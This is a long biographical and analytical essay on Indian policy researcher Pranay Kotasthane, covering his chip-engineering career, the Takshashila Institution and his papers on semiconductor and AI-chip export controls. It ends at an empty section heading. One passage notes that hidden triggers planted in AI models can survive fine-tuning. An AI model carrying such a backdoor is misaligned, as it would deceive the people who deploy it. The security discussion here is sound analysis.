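# Pranay Kotasthane: from chip engineer to public-policy researcher at the Takshashila Institution

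## From chip engineering to the Takshashila Institution

Pranay Kotasthane is an Indian public-policy researcher who started out as a chip engineer. He is deputy director of the Takshashila Institution, an independent centre for public-policy research and teaching in Bengaluru, and chairs its High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, which studies technology and international relations. He writes policy papers on semiconductors and AI chips. His Takshashila staff profile, *Pranay Kotasthane*, also lists three co-written books, a newsletter, *Anticipating the Unintended*, and a Hindi-Urdu podcast, *Puliyabaazi*. He first came to the institution as a student and now also teaches there.

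### The Takshashila Institution

Takshashila grew out of a circle of bloggers who wrote about Indian foreign affairs and public policy, often under pseudonyms, while working day jobs. In April 2007 they started an online magazine, *Pragati*. The Takshashila Institution's *Milestones* dates the think tank's founding to mid-2009 and names seven co-founders: Mukul Asher, Anantha Nageswaran, Nitin Pai, Niranjan Rajadhyaksha, Narayan Ramachandran, Anand Sampath and Sameer Wagle. On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Takshashila Institution*, lists only Pai and Ramachandran, and the Takshashila Institution's *Policy School* gives the founding year as 2010. Pai is the institution's director.

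Pai told Ravichander, in an interview for On Think Tanks, a website about policy institutes, that the institution chooses its subjects loosely. It settles on a few broad areas, lets its researchers follow what interests them, and puts more resources into whatever looks promising. It prefers questions that lie three or five years ahead.

The institution calls itself non-partisan. Its founding values include liberty, open markets, a plural society and the promotion of India's national interest. In a 2013 profile of Rohini Nilekani, one of the institution's donors, Forbes India called it "right-wing" and contrasted it with a left-leaning journal that she also backed. The label was a passing one, probably prompted by the institution's support for open markets. Still, readers can expect Kotasthane's work to start from a liberal, market-friendly view of economics.

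Nilekani gave the founders a grant in October 2009 to start the institution, and Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies' *The Takshashila Institution* lists it as a current grantee. The Infosys Foundation supports its library, according to Give.do's charity listing, *The Takshashila Institution*. Student fees do not cover the full cost of teaching. In *Pay It Forward*, an appeal to its roughly 10,000 alumni, the institution asks for yearly gifts over five years and argues that a wide base of donors keeps its research free of any one donor's preferences. Raising money is still a burden, and Pai advised Ravichander, "if you want to think, don't start a think tank."

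Kotasthane took the institution's best-known course, the Graduate Certificate in Public Policy (GCPP), earlier called the Graduate Course in Public Policy. The first batch had 25 students, and the classes have been online from the start. The Takshashila Institution's *Graduate Certificate in Public Policy* describes a 12-week programme with Saturday classes, in three versions: advanced public policy, technology and policy, and defence and foreign affairs. The institution tells applicants that the work takes seven to ten hours a week, which can fit around a job, and that the fee is ₹42,000 plus tax. Students also attend a three-day policy simulation near Bengaluru. The institution has chosen not to seek government accreditation for the certificate and advises applicants not to treat it as a qualification for advancing a career, though it arguably helped Kotasthane's.

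The Takshashila Institution's 48-week *Post Graduate Programme in Public Policy* covers subjects from microeconomics and public finance to international relations and statistical methods, and ends with a supervised research project.

Kotasthane's own programme has a narrower focus, studying the geopolitics of technology from the standpoint of India's national interest. The Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* lists its subjects as AI, semiconductors, strategic minerals, open technology and advanced computing. Semiconductors connect his engineering and policy careers, and his arguments about them assume some knowledge of how the industry works.

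### How companies make chips, and what export controls do

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electrical circuit. The circuit's basic parts are transistors, which act as switches, and an advanced chip has tens of billions of them. Producing a chip takes three stages: design, manufacture, and assembly and testing.

Chip design starts from a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers describe that behaviour in code. Specialised software turns the code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, a map of where every transistor and wire will sit. Design teams assemble much of a phone processor from ready-made blocks, some of which they license from other firms. They also simulate the circuit heavily before manufacture, since an error found afterwards can cause months of delay.

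The layout then goes to a fab, or chip factory. The fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon, and builds the circuit on it in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film, and remove or add material according to that pattern. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times over a couple of months or more. Companies label successive generations of the process in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. A leading-edge fab costs well over ten billion dollars. Older processes are still heavily used to make "mature" or "legacy" chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment.

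In the last stage, a plant cuts the wafer into individual chips, seals each one in a package with electrical contacts, and tests it. This takes less capital and more labour than a fab.

Some companies do nearly all of this themselves. Texas Instruments, for instance, designs chips and runs its own fabs. Others, such as Qualcomm, mainly design chips and pay outside manufacturers like Taiwan's TSMC to produce them. Countries specialise too. Kotasthane was a guest on an episode of Jordan Schneider's podcast *ChinaTalk* about why India could design chips as well as anyone yet had failed to develop fabs.

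This division of labour gives governments leverage, which they can use through export controls. These rules restrict the sale of listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers. A government typically keeps one list of items, defined by technical thresholds such as a processor's performance, and another of companies it considers risky. A seller whose transaction falls under the rules must apply for a licence, and officials may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. The rules can cover software and technical know-how as well as hardware.

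The United States goes further and applies its controls to some goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology. Since October 2022 it has used them to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines for making such chips, tightening and loosening the terms several times. The AI chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), the type most used to train and run AI models. Such controls work best when there are few suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, has for years been the only commercial seller of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, so a fab that cannot buy from ASML has no ready substitute and therefore has a strong reason to develop one.

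### Seven years in chip design and test

Kotasthane took a B.Tech in electronics and communication at the National Institute of Technology Karnataka, in Surathkal. In *Pranay Kotasthane Talks Public Policy*, a 2021 interview with Amit Varma on the podcast The Seen and the Unseen, he said chips attracted him because so much of the change he saw around him seemed to depend on them. He also said that he had not got into the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's most sought-after engineering colleges, and that he later failed the entrance examination for a master's degree in India. He did not want to go abroad, and he accepted a good job offer from a semiconductor company in Bengaluru.

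According to his staff profile, Kotasthane worked on integrated-circuit design for mobile processors at two Fortune 500 companies, which it does not name. Stackforce's *Pranay Kotasthane*, a copy of his LinkedIn profile, lists him at Texas Instruments from July 2007 to March 2013 and then at Qualcomm until March 2014. Schneider names the same two employers.

At both companies he worked in design for test, a branch of chip design. A finished chip may have a flaw anywhere among its transistors, but a testing machine can reach the circuit only through the contacts on the outside. Design-for-test engineers therefore add extra circuitry at the design stage to make flaws detectable later.

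The most common technique is scan. A chip contains many storage elements that each hold a single bit. The engineer wires these into long chains that operate only in a test mode. The testing machine feeds a known pattern of bits into the chain, lets the circuit run for a step or so, and then reads out the resulting bits. If they differ from what a working chip would produce, the chip has a fault. Engineers measure the quality of a set of tests by its coverage, the share of faults in a standard model of chip failure that the tests would catch.

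According to his profile, Kotasthane designed test architecture for several reusable circuit blocks in his first post at Texas Instruments. As a senior engineer there from December 2010, he generated tests for whole chips and diagnosed faults in finished silicon. He had to keep the number of defective parts per million low and the yield, the proportion of manufactured chips fit for sale, high. These goals can conflict because a stricter test catches more bad chips but may also reject some good ones. At Qualcomm, he inserted scan circuitry, tuned it to reach a set coverage target and helped to train other engineers.

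### The course, and the move to policy

He had been interested in government for some time. In 2008 or 2009, while working, he took and failed the Union Public Service Commission's entrance examination for India's senior civil service. He was also involved in an education non-profit, the Sparsh Foundation, which the Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane featured in NIT Surathkal's alumni newsletter* describes as his own start-up.

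Kotasthane captained his company's cricket team, and he told Varma that during his cricket-playing days there, in 2012 or 2013, an intern mentioned a subject called public policy and a course in it at Takshashila. Kotasthane had read blogs by Pai and Varma but had never come across the term. He had failed to get into government and liked the idea that he could study it from outside.

He joined the fifth GCPP cohort while still working as an engineer. According to his profile, he took the course in 2013 and won the Gomtibai Govindji Award, given to the best student of a cohort. Judging by the interview, two ideas from basic economics struck him most. One was that a voluntary exchange leaves both parties better off, whereas he thinks many people instinctively look for an exploiter and a victim. The other was opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up by choosing one thing over another.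 He cited an experiment in which people weighed alternatives when thinking about their own time and money but forgot to do so when thinking about government spending on public health. He said he had started out with the same blind spot, half-assuming that a government could do everything.

Kotasthane's colleagues pointed out the salary he would give up and that he could not even explain what he was leaving to do. He decided to try it for a year and return to engineering if it did not work out.

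The date of the change is slightly unclear. Kotasthane put it in 2013 in the interview, but according to his profile he left Qualcomm and started at Takshashila in March 2014, and the institution's own history also lists his arrival under 2014. The later date is the better one for the move because it also fits his account to Varma of about seven years in engineering and another seven in policy, counting back from 2021. The course, and perhaps the decision, date from 2013.

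### Posts since 2014

The dates below come from his own profile.

| Post | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Research and policy analyst, geopolitics | March 2014 | March 2015 |
| Teaching fellow | July 2014 | April 2021 |
| Research fellow, geopolitics | April 2015 | June 2017 |
| Head of research | June 2017 | April 2021 |
| Deputy director | February 2021 | present |
| Chair, High-Tech Geopolitics Programme | July 2021 | present |
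| External member, Karnataka State Audit Advisory Board | November 2024 | present |

Other records support the main steps. According to Takshashila's history, he became its first head of research in 2017. *Pranay Kotasthane* (Shruthi Badri, 2022), a page on the institution's website, already listed him as deputy director in January 2022. *India's technology competition with China* (Brookings Institution, 2023), a podcast transcript, gives both of his present titles.

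The audit board is the only post outside Takshashila, and the only source for his membership is his own account. The board itself is an official body. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Administration*, it brings together senior auditors and outside professionals, who advise on what the state's auditors should examine and in what order. That work would suit someone who teaches public finance.

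Takshashila hired Kotasthane to work on geopolitics, and for several years semiconductors hardly figured in his work. His early papers on the institution's publication list cover conflict escalation between India and Pakistan, nuclear fuel supply, a maritime dispute with Bangladesh and the finances of Karnataka. Early episodes of The Seen and the Unseen introduced him as a "defence analyst" and a "foreign policy expert". By the time of the South China Morning Post's undated author page, *Pranay Kotasthane*, he was head of research and leading a project on the geopolitics of semiconductors. His engineering background thus became useful again only after he had learned policy research, at an institution whose director says he lets researchers follow their interests.

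### Does engineering prepare a person for policy?

Varma, who uses "the engineering mindset" as a term of criticism, raised a doubt about engineers who take up public policy. He argued that people trained to design intricate things come to believe they can design an economy or a country in the same way. When the plan fails, they look for the mistake and try again. In his view, it takes unusual humility to accept that no one can control something as large as a society, a language or a market from the top down.

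Kotasthane replied that his training had mostly helped him. In his view, engineering and policy are both about getting something done. In policy there is a goal, every route to it has drawbacks, and there is never enough data or time. Good training in an academic discipline may give a deeper understanding of the problem, but an adviser cannot stop at saying that the world is complicated and must eventually recommend something he knows is imperfect. Kotasthane said that public policy applies economic reasoning as engineering applies physics and medicine applies biology, though he added that policy also has to draw on history, sociology and social psychology.

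He accepted that the temptation Varma described was real and said he tried to avoid it. But he thought engineering itself offered some protection, because engineers soon learn, from problems such as current leaking where they did not want it, that perfect solutions do not exist. A society is vastly more complex than any circuit, with many causes behind every outcome, and a diagram of what causes what quickly becomes unmanageable.

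The comparison with leakage answers only part of the objection, because engineers can measure leakage and allow for it, while people respond to new rules by changing what they do, sometimes to get round them. Kotasthane made much the same point a little later in the conversation, when he said that the people affected by a policy have agency and motives of their own, which differ between cultures. He claims that analysts can foresee some of these reactions, not that they can control them. A government that caps the price of heart stents, for example, should expect stents to disappear from the market or get worse, and it doesn't need to try the policy on millions of patients to find out.

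His own story gives a different reason to doubt his claim about trade-offs. When he took the GCPP, he had been an engineer for more than five years, in a job that involved balancing defects against yield. Yet he says the course taught him to ask what a government gives up when it spends money. Engineering may well have made him comfortable with imperfect answers, but he seems to have learned where the trade-offs in public policy lay only when he studied economics.

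## Policy papers on semiconductors and AI chips

Kotasthane returned to chips around 2020, this time studying them as a policy researcher. Most of that work is part of the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme, whose researchers have also written about data centres, satellite internet, nuclear fusion and the security of electronic hardware. They also publish a yearly survey of AI governance and a newsletter, *Technopolitik*. On the Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page, they say they prefer competitive markets and open technologies, and Kotasthane favours both in his own papers.

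Kotasthane moved gradually towards semiconductors, according to the Takshashila Institution's list of his publications. His early papers on Pakistan were followed by studies of public health spending and of staffing at India's foreign intelligence agency. During the pandemic he wrote mostly about Covid-19. In 2021 he began publishing papers on chips, which covered India's strengths and weaknesses in the industry, trade policy, cooperation with Taiwan and the European Union, and the role of semiconductors in the Russia-Ukraine war. He still wrote about defence spending during this period, in a book chapter titled "Neither Guns nor Butter". He turned to AI chips last, in a blog post on Nvidia's sales to China and then a longer brief in April 2026.

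Governments were changing their agendas too. Kotasthane (2023), in *High-Technology Geopolitics in the Post-Pandemic World*, described the first meeting of a US-India technology initiative that January. The two sides discussed "innovation bridges" and expos, although one might have expected talk of intelligence sharing and terrorism because India's national security adviser led its delegation.

### A chip partnership for the Quad

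The Quad is a loose grouping of India, the US, Japan and Australia. At their first summit, in March 2021, its leaders set up a working group on critical and emerging technologies without specifying which ones. In *Siliconpolitik*, a paper for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, Kotasthane (2021) proposed that they start with semiconductors. He called chips "metacritical", meaning that progress in most other critical and emerging technologies, including AI and 5G, depends on progress in chips.

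Several governments were then preparing subsidies to bring chipmaking home. Kotasthane expected these to produce a few national champions but fall well short of self-sufficiency, partly because governments would have to keep spending to keep up. TSMC was planning a $12 billion plant in Arizona to make 5-nanometre chips from 2024, but he expected the leading edge to have moved on by then, so catching up would take another large investment. TSMC did begin producing 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022. A country that kept spending would still depend on others for materials, equipment, packaging and much else. Even Intel, which made most of the chips it designed, had 16,000 suppliers around the world.

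He therefore wanted each Quad member to contribute what it already did well. The table shows his 2021 assessment. "Fabless" companies design chips but own no fabs.

| Country | What it would contribute | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design (62% of fabless revenue in 2018), design software, manufacturing equipment | Low-cost manufacturing, testing and packaging |
| Japan | Light-sensitive coatings, nearly 70% of the world's etching gas, over half of its silicon wafers | A strong design industry (1% of fabless revenue) |
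| Australia | Silica, gallium and indium deposits, mining skills, materials research | Large chip companies, risk capital, a deep pool of talent |
| India | Large numbers of engineers who can handle a whole design cycle | Its own intellectual property, risk capital, commercial fabs |

The partnership's main goal would be to have enough spare capacity that no adversary could dominate the supply chain. A secondary goal would be to gain enough expertise to outpace China and, if relations worsened, to restrict China's access to the technology. Kotasthane suggested that the four partners jointly fund fabs for older chips, at 28 nanometres and above, which 5G radios and electric vehicles would still need. He also wanted cheaper access to design software, whose licence fees help keep India's engineers working on other companies' products. He recommended joint work on RISC-V, a free alternative to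 the instruction sets (the basic commands a processor understands) that Intel and Arm control.

The plan's weak point is that it leaves out Taiwan at first. Kotasthane acknowledged that none of the four Quad members could manufacture leading-edge chips, and he proposed bringing in Taiwan and South Korea later. He wanted the Quad to go first because only its members had a clear motive for outpacing China, while others might hedge or wait. That may be sound diplomacy, but it postpones the hardest part of the problem, leading-edge manufacturing.

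In September 2021 the Quad's leaders announced an initiative to map chip capacity and identify vulnerabilities. In *The Quad Makes the First Siliconpolitik Move*, Kotasthane (2021) welcomed it as a shift away from national self-sufficiency and proposed further steps, including a jointly held fund and a roadmap for new fabs. He also asked the US to loosen its restrictions on technology transfer to partners, drawing on proposals by Stephen Ezell, an American policy analyst. Kotasthane and Ezell later made the case together in a Times of India article, which Ezell (2022) introduced in *Three Ideas for Four Countries Hunting for Chips* on the day of the next leaders' summit in Japan.

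### The AI Diffusion Framework and Tinbergen's rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of export rules for advanced AI chips and some AI model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) ranked the framework among the administration's most ambitious economic measures. The framework sorted countries into three tiers. The US and 18 close allies had unrestricted access, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia had none, and the rest, including India, could buy within limits.

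Kotasthane's first reaction was calm, and he told The Hindu, "All in all, it does not seem to be a big deal" (Takshashila Institution, *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in The Hindu*). Large Indian data centres might want to become validated end users, which are companies that US officials clear in advance. He was more interested in India's absence from the trusted group, which he attributed to chips leaking to Russia. He added that start-ups could still fill small orders easily (Takshashila Institution, *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in MediaNama*).

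His colleagues' reading of the rules supports that calm. In a January 2025 Takshashila Institution article on India's access to GPUs, they explained that the limit of 50,000 chips, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents, applied to one licensing route until 2027. An agreement between the two governments could double it, and companies with advance clearance had separate quotas. Kotasthane later said that the framework "would have capped India's chip imports" at 50,000, which leaves out the possible doubling and the separate quotas.

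The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. Kotasthane and three colleagues assessed the repeal in the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*. They thought India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years, since the limits far exceeded demand. They worried more about the framework's indirect effects. A multinational's technology centre in India might have had to seek permission for its chips, or go without once the country reached its limit, so investment and engineers would have moved to first-tier countries.

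According to the same article, Kotasthane argued that the framework broke Tinbergen's rule. Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, showed that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments. In the simplest case, each target is a linear function of the instruments, so hitting *n* targets means solving *n* equations. With fewer than *n* instruments, there are more equations than unknowns and usually no solution. For example, a central bank that controls only an interest rate cannot set inflation and the exchange rate independently.

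Kotasthane identified four goals that US officials were pursuing with a single instrument, export controls: keeping their country's lead in AI, managing security risks, letting American companies sell abroad and advancing foreign policy. Tightening the limits on India might help with the first two but reduce American companies' sales and goodwill toward the US government.

Tinbergen's rule fits the case only loosely. Officials had combined country limits with company clearances, security conditions and controls on model weights, which arguably count as several instruments. Tinbergen's result also concerns hitting every target exactly, whereas a government may knowingly accept a little less of one goal for more of another. Still, the goals did conflict, and second-tier countries would have borne much of the burden. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that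 these countries might gradually move away from US technology and turn to open-source AI. When the Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule, it cited damage to diplomatic relations as well as the burden on companies.

### The April 2026 brief on GPUs for China

US policy on China also kept changing. After the US broadened its export controls in October 2023, Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, designed the H20, a weaker chip it could still sell in China. The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, but Chinese officials then told Chinese companies to stop buying it. In January 2026 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, with a 25% surcharge going to the US government. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticised these reversals because allies plan their own chip and AI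 industries around US policy.

In *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, Kotasthane (2026) approached the question from India's side. In the American debate, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell, while Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wants to restrict sales and has compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Kotasthane complains that countries like India must live with the result and have no say in it.

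He first questions the reasoning behind the controls, which is that without advanced chips and the machines that make them, China will lack the computing power it needs for capable AI. He accepts that the controls have held back Chinese chipmaking. SMIC, China's top chipmaker, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and remains at 7 nanometres, while TSMC has moved to 3 and beyond. But he thinks limits on computing power have not stopped China from developing capable AI, citing DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese model families that compete near the frontier.

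He explains the failure using Huang's picture of AI as a five-layer cake: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. A country that is weak in one layer can make up for it in others. Chinese firms have used abundant electricity to run larger numbers of inefficient chips, improved their algorithms and assigned many engineers to the problem. He concludes that restricting chips brings diminishing returns, though restricting the best lithography machines may still make limited sense.

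The second argument places India in the same five layers.

| Layer | India's position, according to Kotasthane |
|---|---|
| Energy | Low consumption per person, and regulation that slows new supply |
| Chips | Design centres for nearly all the top 25 fabless companies, but little Indian-owned intellectual property; one commercial fab under construction |
| Infrastructure | About 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, roughly a tenth of the US or Chinese level; a hot climate that makes cooling harder |
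| Models | An early domestic model with 105 billion parameters, from the company Sarvam AI, well short of the frontier in scale |
| Applications | The strongest layer, thanks to IT services firms that can install and adapt AI for businesses worldwide |

He calls India a "consumer-integrator" because it builds services with chips and models from elsewhere. That can be a good business, as India's IT industry has shown, but it gives the country different interests from the US, which dominates several layers, and from China, which is trying to build them all.

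His third argument, which follows from this position, is that India gains from having several competing AI ecosystems, including China's. India cannot build all five layers itself in the foreseeable future, and a supplier without competitors has less reason to offer reliable access on fair terms. Chinese labs publish the weights of many models, which Indian companies can download and run on American hardware. India can therefore benefit from Chinese AI while refusing Chinese chips, as he thinks it should on security grounds. He also argues that India should hesitate to endorse a US policy that would leave it with one supplier if it succeeded, and that it should stay out of any coalition to restrict the release of open models.

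Kotasthane makes an exception for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. Nobody can audit a model's training data afterwards, and research has found that some hidden triggers survive fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a new use. He believes fine-tuning deals with the main security concerns for ordinary commercial work. But a trigger that can survive fine-tuning in a military model can also survive it in a bank's model, though the bank may decide to accept that risk.

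Kotasthane's fourth argument is about India's priorities. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping meant to secure supplies of chips, chip-making software and equipment. Membership guarantees no particular quantity or price, so he wants India to negotiate specific commitments on computing power and access to models. He also wants India to mix American, Chinese and domestic models, reserve sovereign systems for a narrow set of sensitive uses, and speed up the adoption of AI in industry and public services.

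Kotasthane wants the government to fund open-source software that sits between AI programs and the hardware, so that the same program runs on chips from Nvidia, AMD or anyone else. Indian engineers know CUDA, the platform for programming Nvidia's GPUs, well. This makes them employable anywhere but ties their work to one company's chips. He told Agarwal, in *Pranay Kotasthane on navigating an uncertain world*, that India already has some of the skills needed to build the open-source alternative, one level higher in the software stack, in Python. Funding this software would also cost far less than subsidising fabs.

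Events since the brief have mostly supported his worry about access. According to a 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, a US licensing office lost a fifth of its staff in a year and now takes months over approvals that used to take weeks. Indian defence-technology firms are responding with software that can run on many kinds of chip, much as he recommends. The article also raises a drawback he doesn't discuss, which is that systems built this way may work poorly with American ones. This matters if the Indian and US navies want to track submarines together.

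### The case for controls

Kotasthane states his main claim more strongly in his summary than in the body of the brief, where it is much easier to defend. In the summary, he writes that the controls "failed to restrict AI capability". In the body, he writes that they succeeded "only partially", perhaps gained the US two or three years in leading-edge chips, and quite likely left some Chinese AI firms short of computing power.

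A 2025 Takshashila Institution article that Kotasthane co-wrote describes a steep rise in Malaysia's imports of computing equipment, including AI chips, during the US restrictions. Chinese companies were reportedly the main clients of the data centres there. If they kept some of their access to the chips, China's progress does not show that denying it chips fails.

DeepSeek raises a similar problem. The brief itself notes that DeepSeek trained on hardware equivalent to the H800, an Nvidia chip that US officials restricted only in October 2023. The 2025 Takshashila Institution article also reports that a US congressional committee accused the company of using restricted chips. DeepSeek's engineers found ways to train a strong model with less computing power, which is evidence that they used scarce chips well but much weaker evidence of what they could have done without them.

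People who favour controls disagree with Kotasthane about which ones have worked. ChinaTalk's *Biden's final export control salvo* praised the original 2022 rules and credited the 2023 update with closing major loopholes in GPU sales, but judged that the controls were not slowing China's progress in advanced chipmaking. Kotasthane sees more success in chipmaking and less in AI.

He argues more convincingly that, in the long run, cutting off a customer gives it a reason to develop a substitute. He told Agarwal that leverage over a resource is like a card that loses value once played. When Japan occupied the rubber-producing countries of Southeast Asia during the Second World War, Western manufacturers quickly scaled up synthetic rubber. But he notes that the technique had existed since 1908. China has no equally mature substitute for the best lithography machines, and he says its chipmakers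 are still behind after several years of trying.

Chip controls probably still slow Chinese AI, at least where they are enforced, but they also encourage China to build its own industry. Even a short delay could matter a great deal if AI resembles a weapon, as Amodei's comparison implies. It matters less if AI is a general-purpose technology whose value comes from wide use, as Kotasthane believes.

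His verdict on the controls is also in tension with his advice to India. He illustrates the debate with a diagram of two feedback loops. If the US sells chips to China, Chinese developers stay on American technology, and their purchases fund the research that keeps it competitive. If the US refuses, China works harder on substitutes, and each success encourages more. He argues that India gets Chinese open models either way, and that the US decision changes only the commercial health of India's American supplier. But this assumes that denial fails. India would lose those models only if denial worked, and that loss was his reason for opposing denial.

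The remaining danger, a weakened Nvidia, looks remote for now because the company's revenue more than doubled in its 2025 financial year with the controls in force. The diagram also doesn't account for scarcity. When GPUs are in short supply, sending a chip to China may mean an Indian buyer has to wait for one.

### AI regulation, safety and risk

Kotasthane's published work on AI is mainly about chips, trade and strategy, and he mostly mentions AI's risks in passing. In *#157 Tech Geopolitics ICYMI*, published in Technopolitik in May 2026, he examined China's decision to stop Meta from buying the AI company Manus. He thought it significant that the order came from the state planning commission rather than the antitrust regulator, which China has often used for security purposes under the guise of protecting competition.

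The 2025 article on the diffusion framework comes closest to taking a position on regulation. Kotasthane and his co-authors opposed a US bill that would require location tracking in advanced chips, and they called hardware that limits what a chip can do "a bad idea". They argued that such features would raise costs, restrict harmless uses and undermine other countries' autonomy, while determined offenders might get round them. They preferred an international consensus based on open standards and voluntary disclosure, but did not explain what would happen if a developer chose not to disclose. They also wrote that the latest models were not drastically more advanced than their predecessors.

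Less than a year later, Kotasthane wrote about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company delayed its public release while American firms patched their systems. Some people saw the model as a reason to keep chips from China. In the April brief, Kotasthane replied that other companies would soon catch up, and that the US and China have both used offensive cyber capabilities, so it makes little sense to treat the danger as specific to China. He blamed the lack of credible AI governance, which neither country has supplied, and concluded that India should improve its own defences. Better defences would help no matter who builds such a model. But if rivals are close behind, delaying them would also give defenders more time to patch, and he does not address that.

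In June 2026 the US government went beyond chips and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company disabled both models for all customers to comply. The restrictions on Fable 5 had ended by early July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Kotasthane does not appear to have commented publicly on the order, but it is a clear example of the unreliable access he had warned about two months earlier. An Indian company that depended on those models would have lost access even with a guaranteed supply of GPUs, while an open model already on its own servers would have kept running.

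## The books

Kotasthane has co-written three books for general readers, while his policy papers are mostly for people who already follow chips and trade. *Missing in Action* and *We, the Citizens* introduce public policy through Indian examples, and *When the Chips Are Down* covers the geopolitics of semiconductors. Before these, he co-edited *India's Marathon*, a collection of essays on the world after the Covid-19 pandemic.

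### State, market and society

Penguin published *Missing in Action: Why You Should Care About Public Policy* in January 2023. Kotasthane wrote it with Raghu S. Jaitley, his co-writer on the newsletter. In ThePrint's *New book aims to make public policy ‘interesting’*, they describe it as a "pop public policy book" made up of stories, with no formal interviews or field reporting. The first part is about the Indian state and its failures, the second about how the state deals with markets and businesses, and the third about its relationship with society.

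Kotasthane and Jaitley think Indians too often judge a policy by the party or politician behind it rather than by its consequences. Many people have also stopped questioning the state. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Missing in Action*, the privileged have given up on it and everyone else has settled for short-term benefits. In the book's introduction, Kotasthane and Jaitley (2023) hope that citizens who understand policy will demand better policy and that politicians will supply it. They admit this works only if people have time and attention for such debates. The people most likely to buy a book on public policy probably have both already, which limits how much the book can change what voters at large demand.

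Both this book and the later comic explain policy through three forces. The state makes rules and can punish people who break them. In markets, people trade voluntarily. Society is the rest of collective life, including families, communities, voluntary groups and their customs. Kotasthane and Jaitley say they have strong faith in markets but recognise their limits, and see critical roles for the state and society.

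"Societism" is Kotasthane's name for the view that society has its own role beside the state and the market. It usefully corrects the habit of treating every public problem as a choice between government and private business. Neighbours may keep a street clean without a law or a payment, for example, because they expect it of each other. But society is much less organised than a government or a company, so nobody in particular is responsible when it fails, and its customs may be part of the problem.

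Kotasthane gave a good example of this kind of reasoning in Schneider and Ottinger's *India's Chip War* (2024), a podcast conversation with the historian Chris Miller. To help small manufacturers, India once reserved certain products for them, starting with handicraft toys and extending to electronics by the 1990s. This held back electronics, because a company that made a reserved product had to stay small and could not bring in more capital and machinery. Software grew partly because the state ignored it. Officials thought it too unimportant to restrict, and software firms escaped the limits because they came under the law for shops and offices, which made hiring and firing easier.

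The book sold well and won praise, though some of it came from people close to the authors. Rohini Nilekani, a Takshashila donor, and Amit Varma, who used to edit its magazine, both endorsed it. Fahad Hasin, reviewing it for the Hindustan Times, liked its "simple but powerful frameworks". Ashish Kulkarni, who blogs about economics, used it as a textbook for 13- and 14-year-olds and found it rigorous but light. One of his students called sarcasm the authors' "secret superpower".

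### Policy in comics

*We, the Citizens: Strengthening the Indian Republic*, which Penguin published in 2024, is for an even wider audience. Khyati Pathak, an IT consultant turned artist, took the GCPP and sent her teachers a five-page cartoon summary of it. Kotasthane told The Hindu in an interview that he and Anupam Manur, who teaches economics at Takshashila, were "blown away" and thought it could become a book. The three wrote the book as conversations between characters who represent ordinary citizens. The Takshashila Institution describes it as a book for all ages about what a republic is, how markets work and how society brings about change.

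One chapter, "There is Just One Rajnikanth!", takes its title from the Tamil film star Rajinikanth, who on screen splits one bullet to deal with two villains. The authors warn that a government that tries to meet many objectives with one policy often meets none of them. This is an informal version of Tinbergen's rule, which Kotasthane used a year later to criticize the US framework for AI chips. The joke is easier to remember than the rule but overstates it, since a single policy can serve two goals quite well when they don't conflict.

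The comic has had less critical attention than the other books. The Takshashila Institution's *Book Review of “WE, THE CITIZENS”* quotes an Open magazine review that praised the comic for breaking complex ideas into easy chapters and for addressing what democracy means to ordinary people.

### When the Chips Are Down

Bloomsbury India published *When the Chips Are Down: A Deep Dive into a Global Crisis* in November 2023. Kotasthane had started writing about semiconductors in 2019, after the US restricted chip sales to the Chinese companies ZTE and, later, Huawei. He turned the subject into a course at Takshashila, and on the last slide he asked whether anyone wanted to help write a book. Abhiram Manchi, an engineer at the chipmaker Infineon, said yes. In *The Semiconductor Wars*, an episode of The Seen and the Unseen, they told Varma that they had worked on the book for two and a half years,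 with a call every Monday at 9 p.m., and had met in person only once.

They had Indian readers in mind. Kotasthane was annoyed by conferences at which Indians asked foreign experts whether India should build a fab, since he thought India's government, markets and society should decide that. He also complained that Miller's *Chip War*, the best-known book on the subject, mentioned India only twice.

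Manchi wrote most of the history, while Kotasthane compared countries and worked out the frameworks. This may explain why the reviewer in *Will the Chips Get “Up” in India*, a January 2026 post on the Takshashila Institution's own blog, said the chapters "seem disjointed at times". The reviewer also found the book well researched and thought it could serve as a template for books on other technologies.

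The most detailed review, *Semiconductor Geopolitics* (Kumar, 2024), also appeared in a publication with close ties to Kotasthane, Indian Public Policy Review, which Manur edits. Shree Kumar, a systems architect, called the book essential reading for Indian policymakers but disagreed with several of its recommendations.

### Why some states innovate

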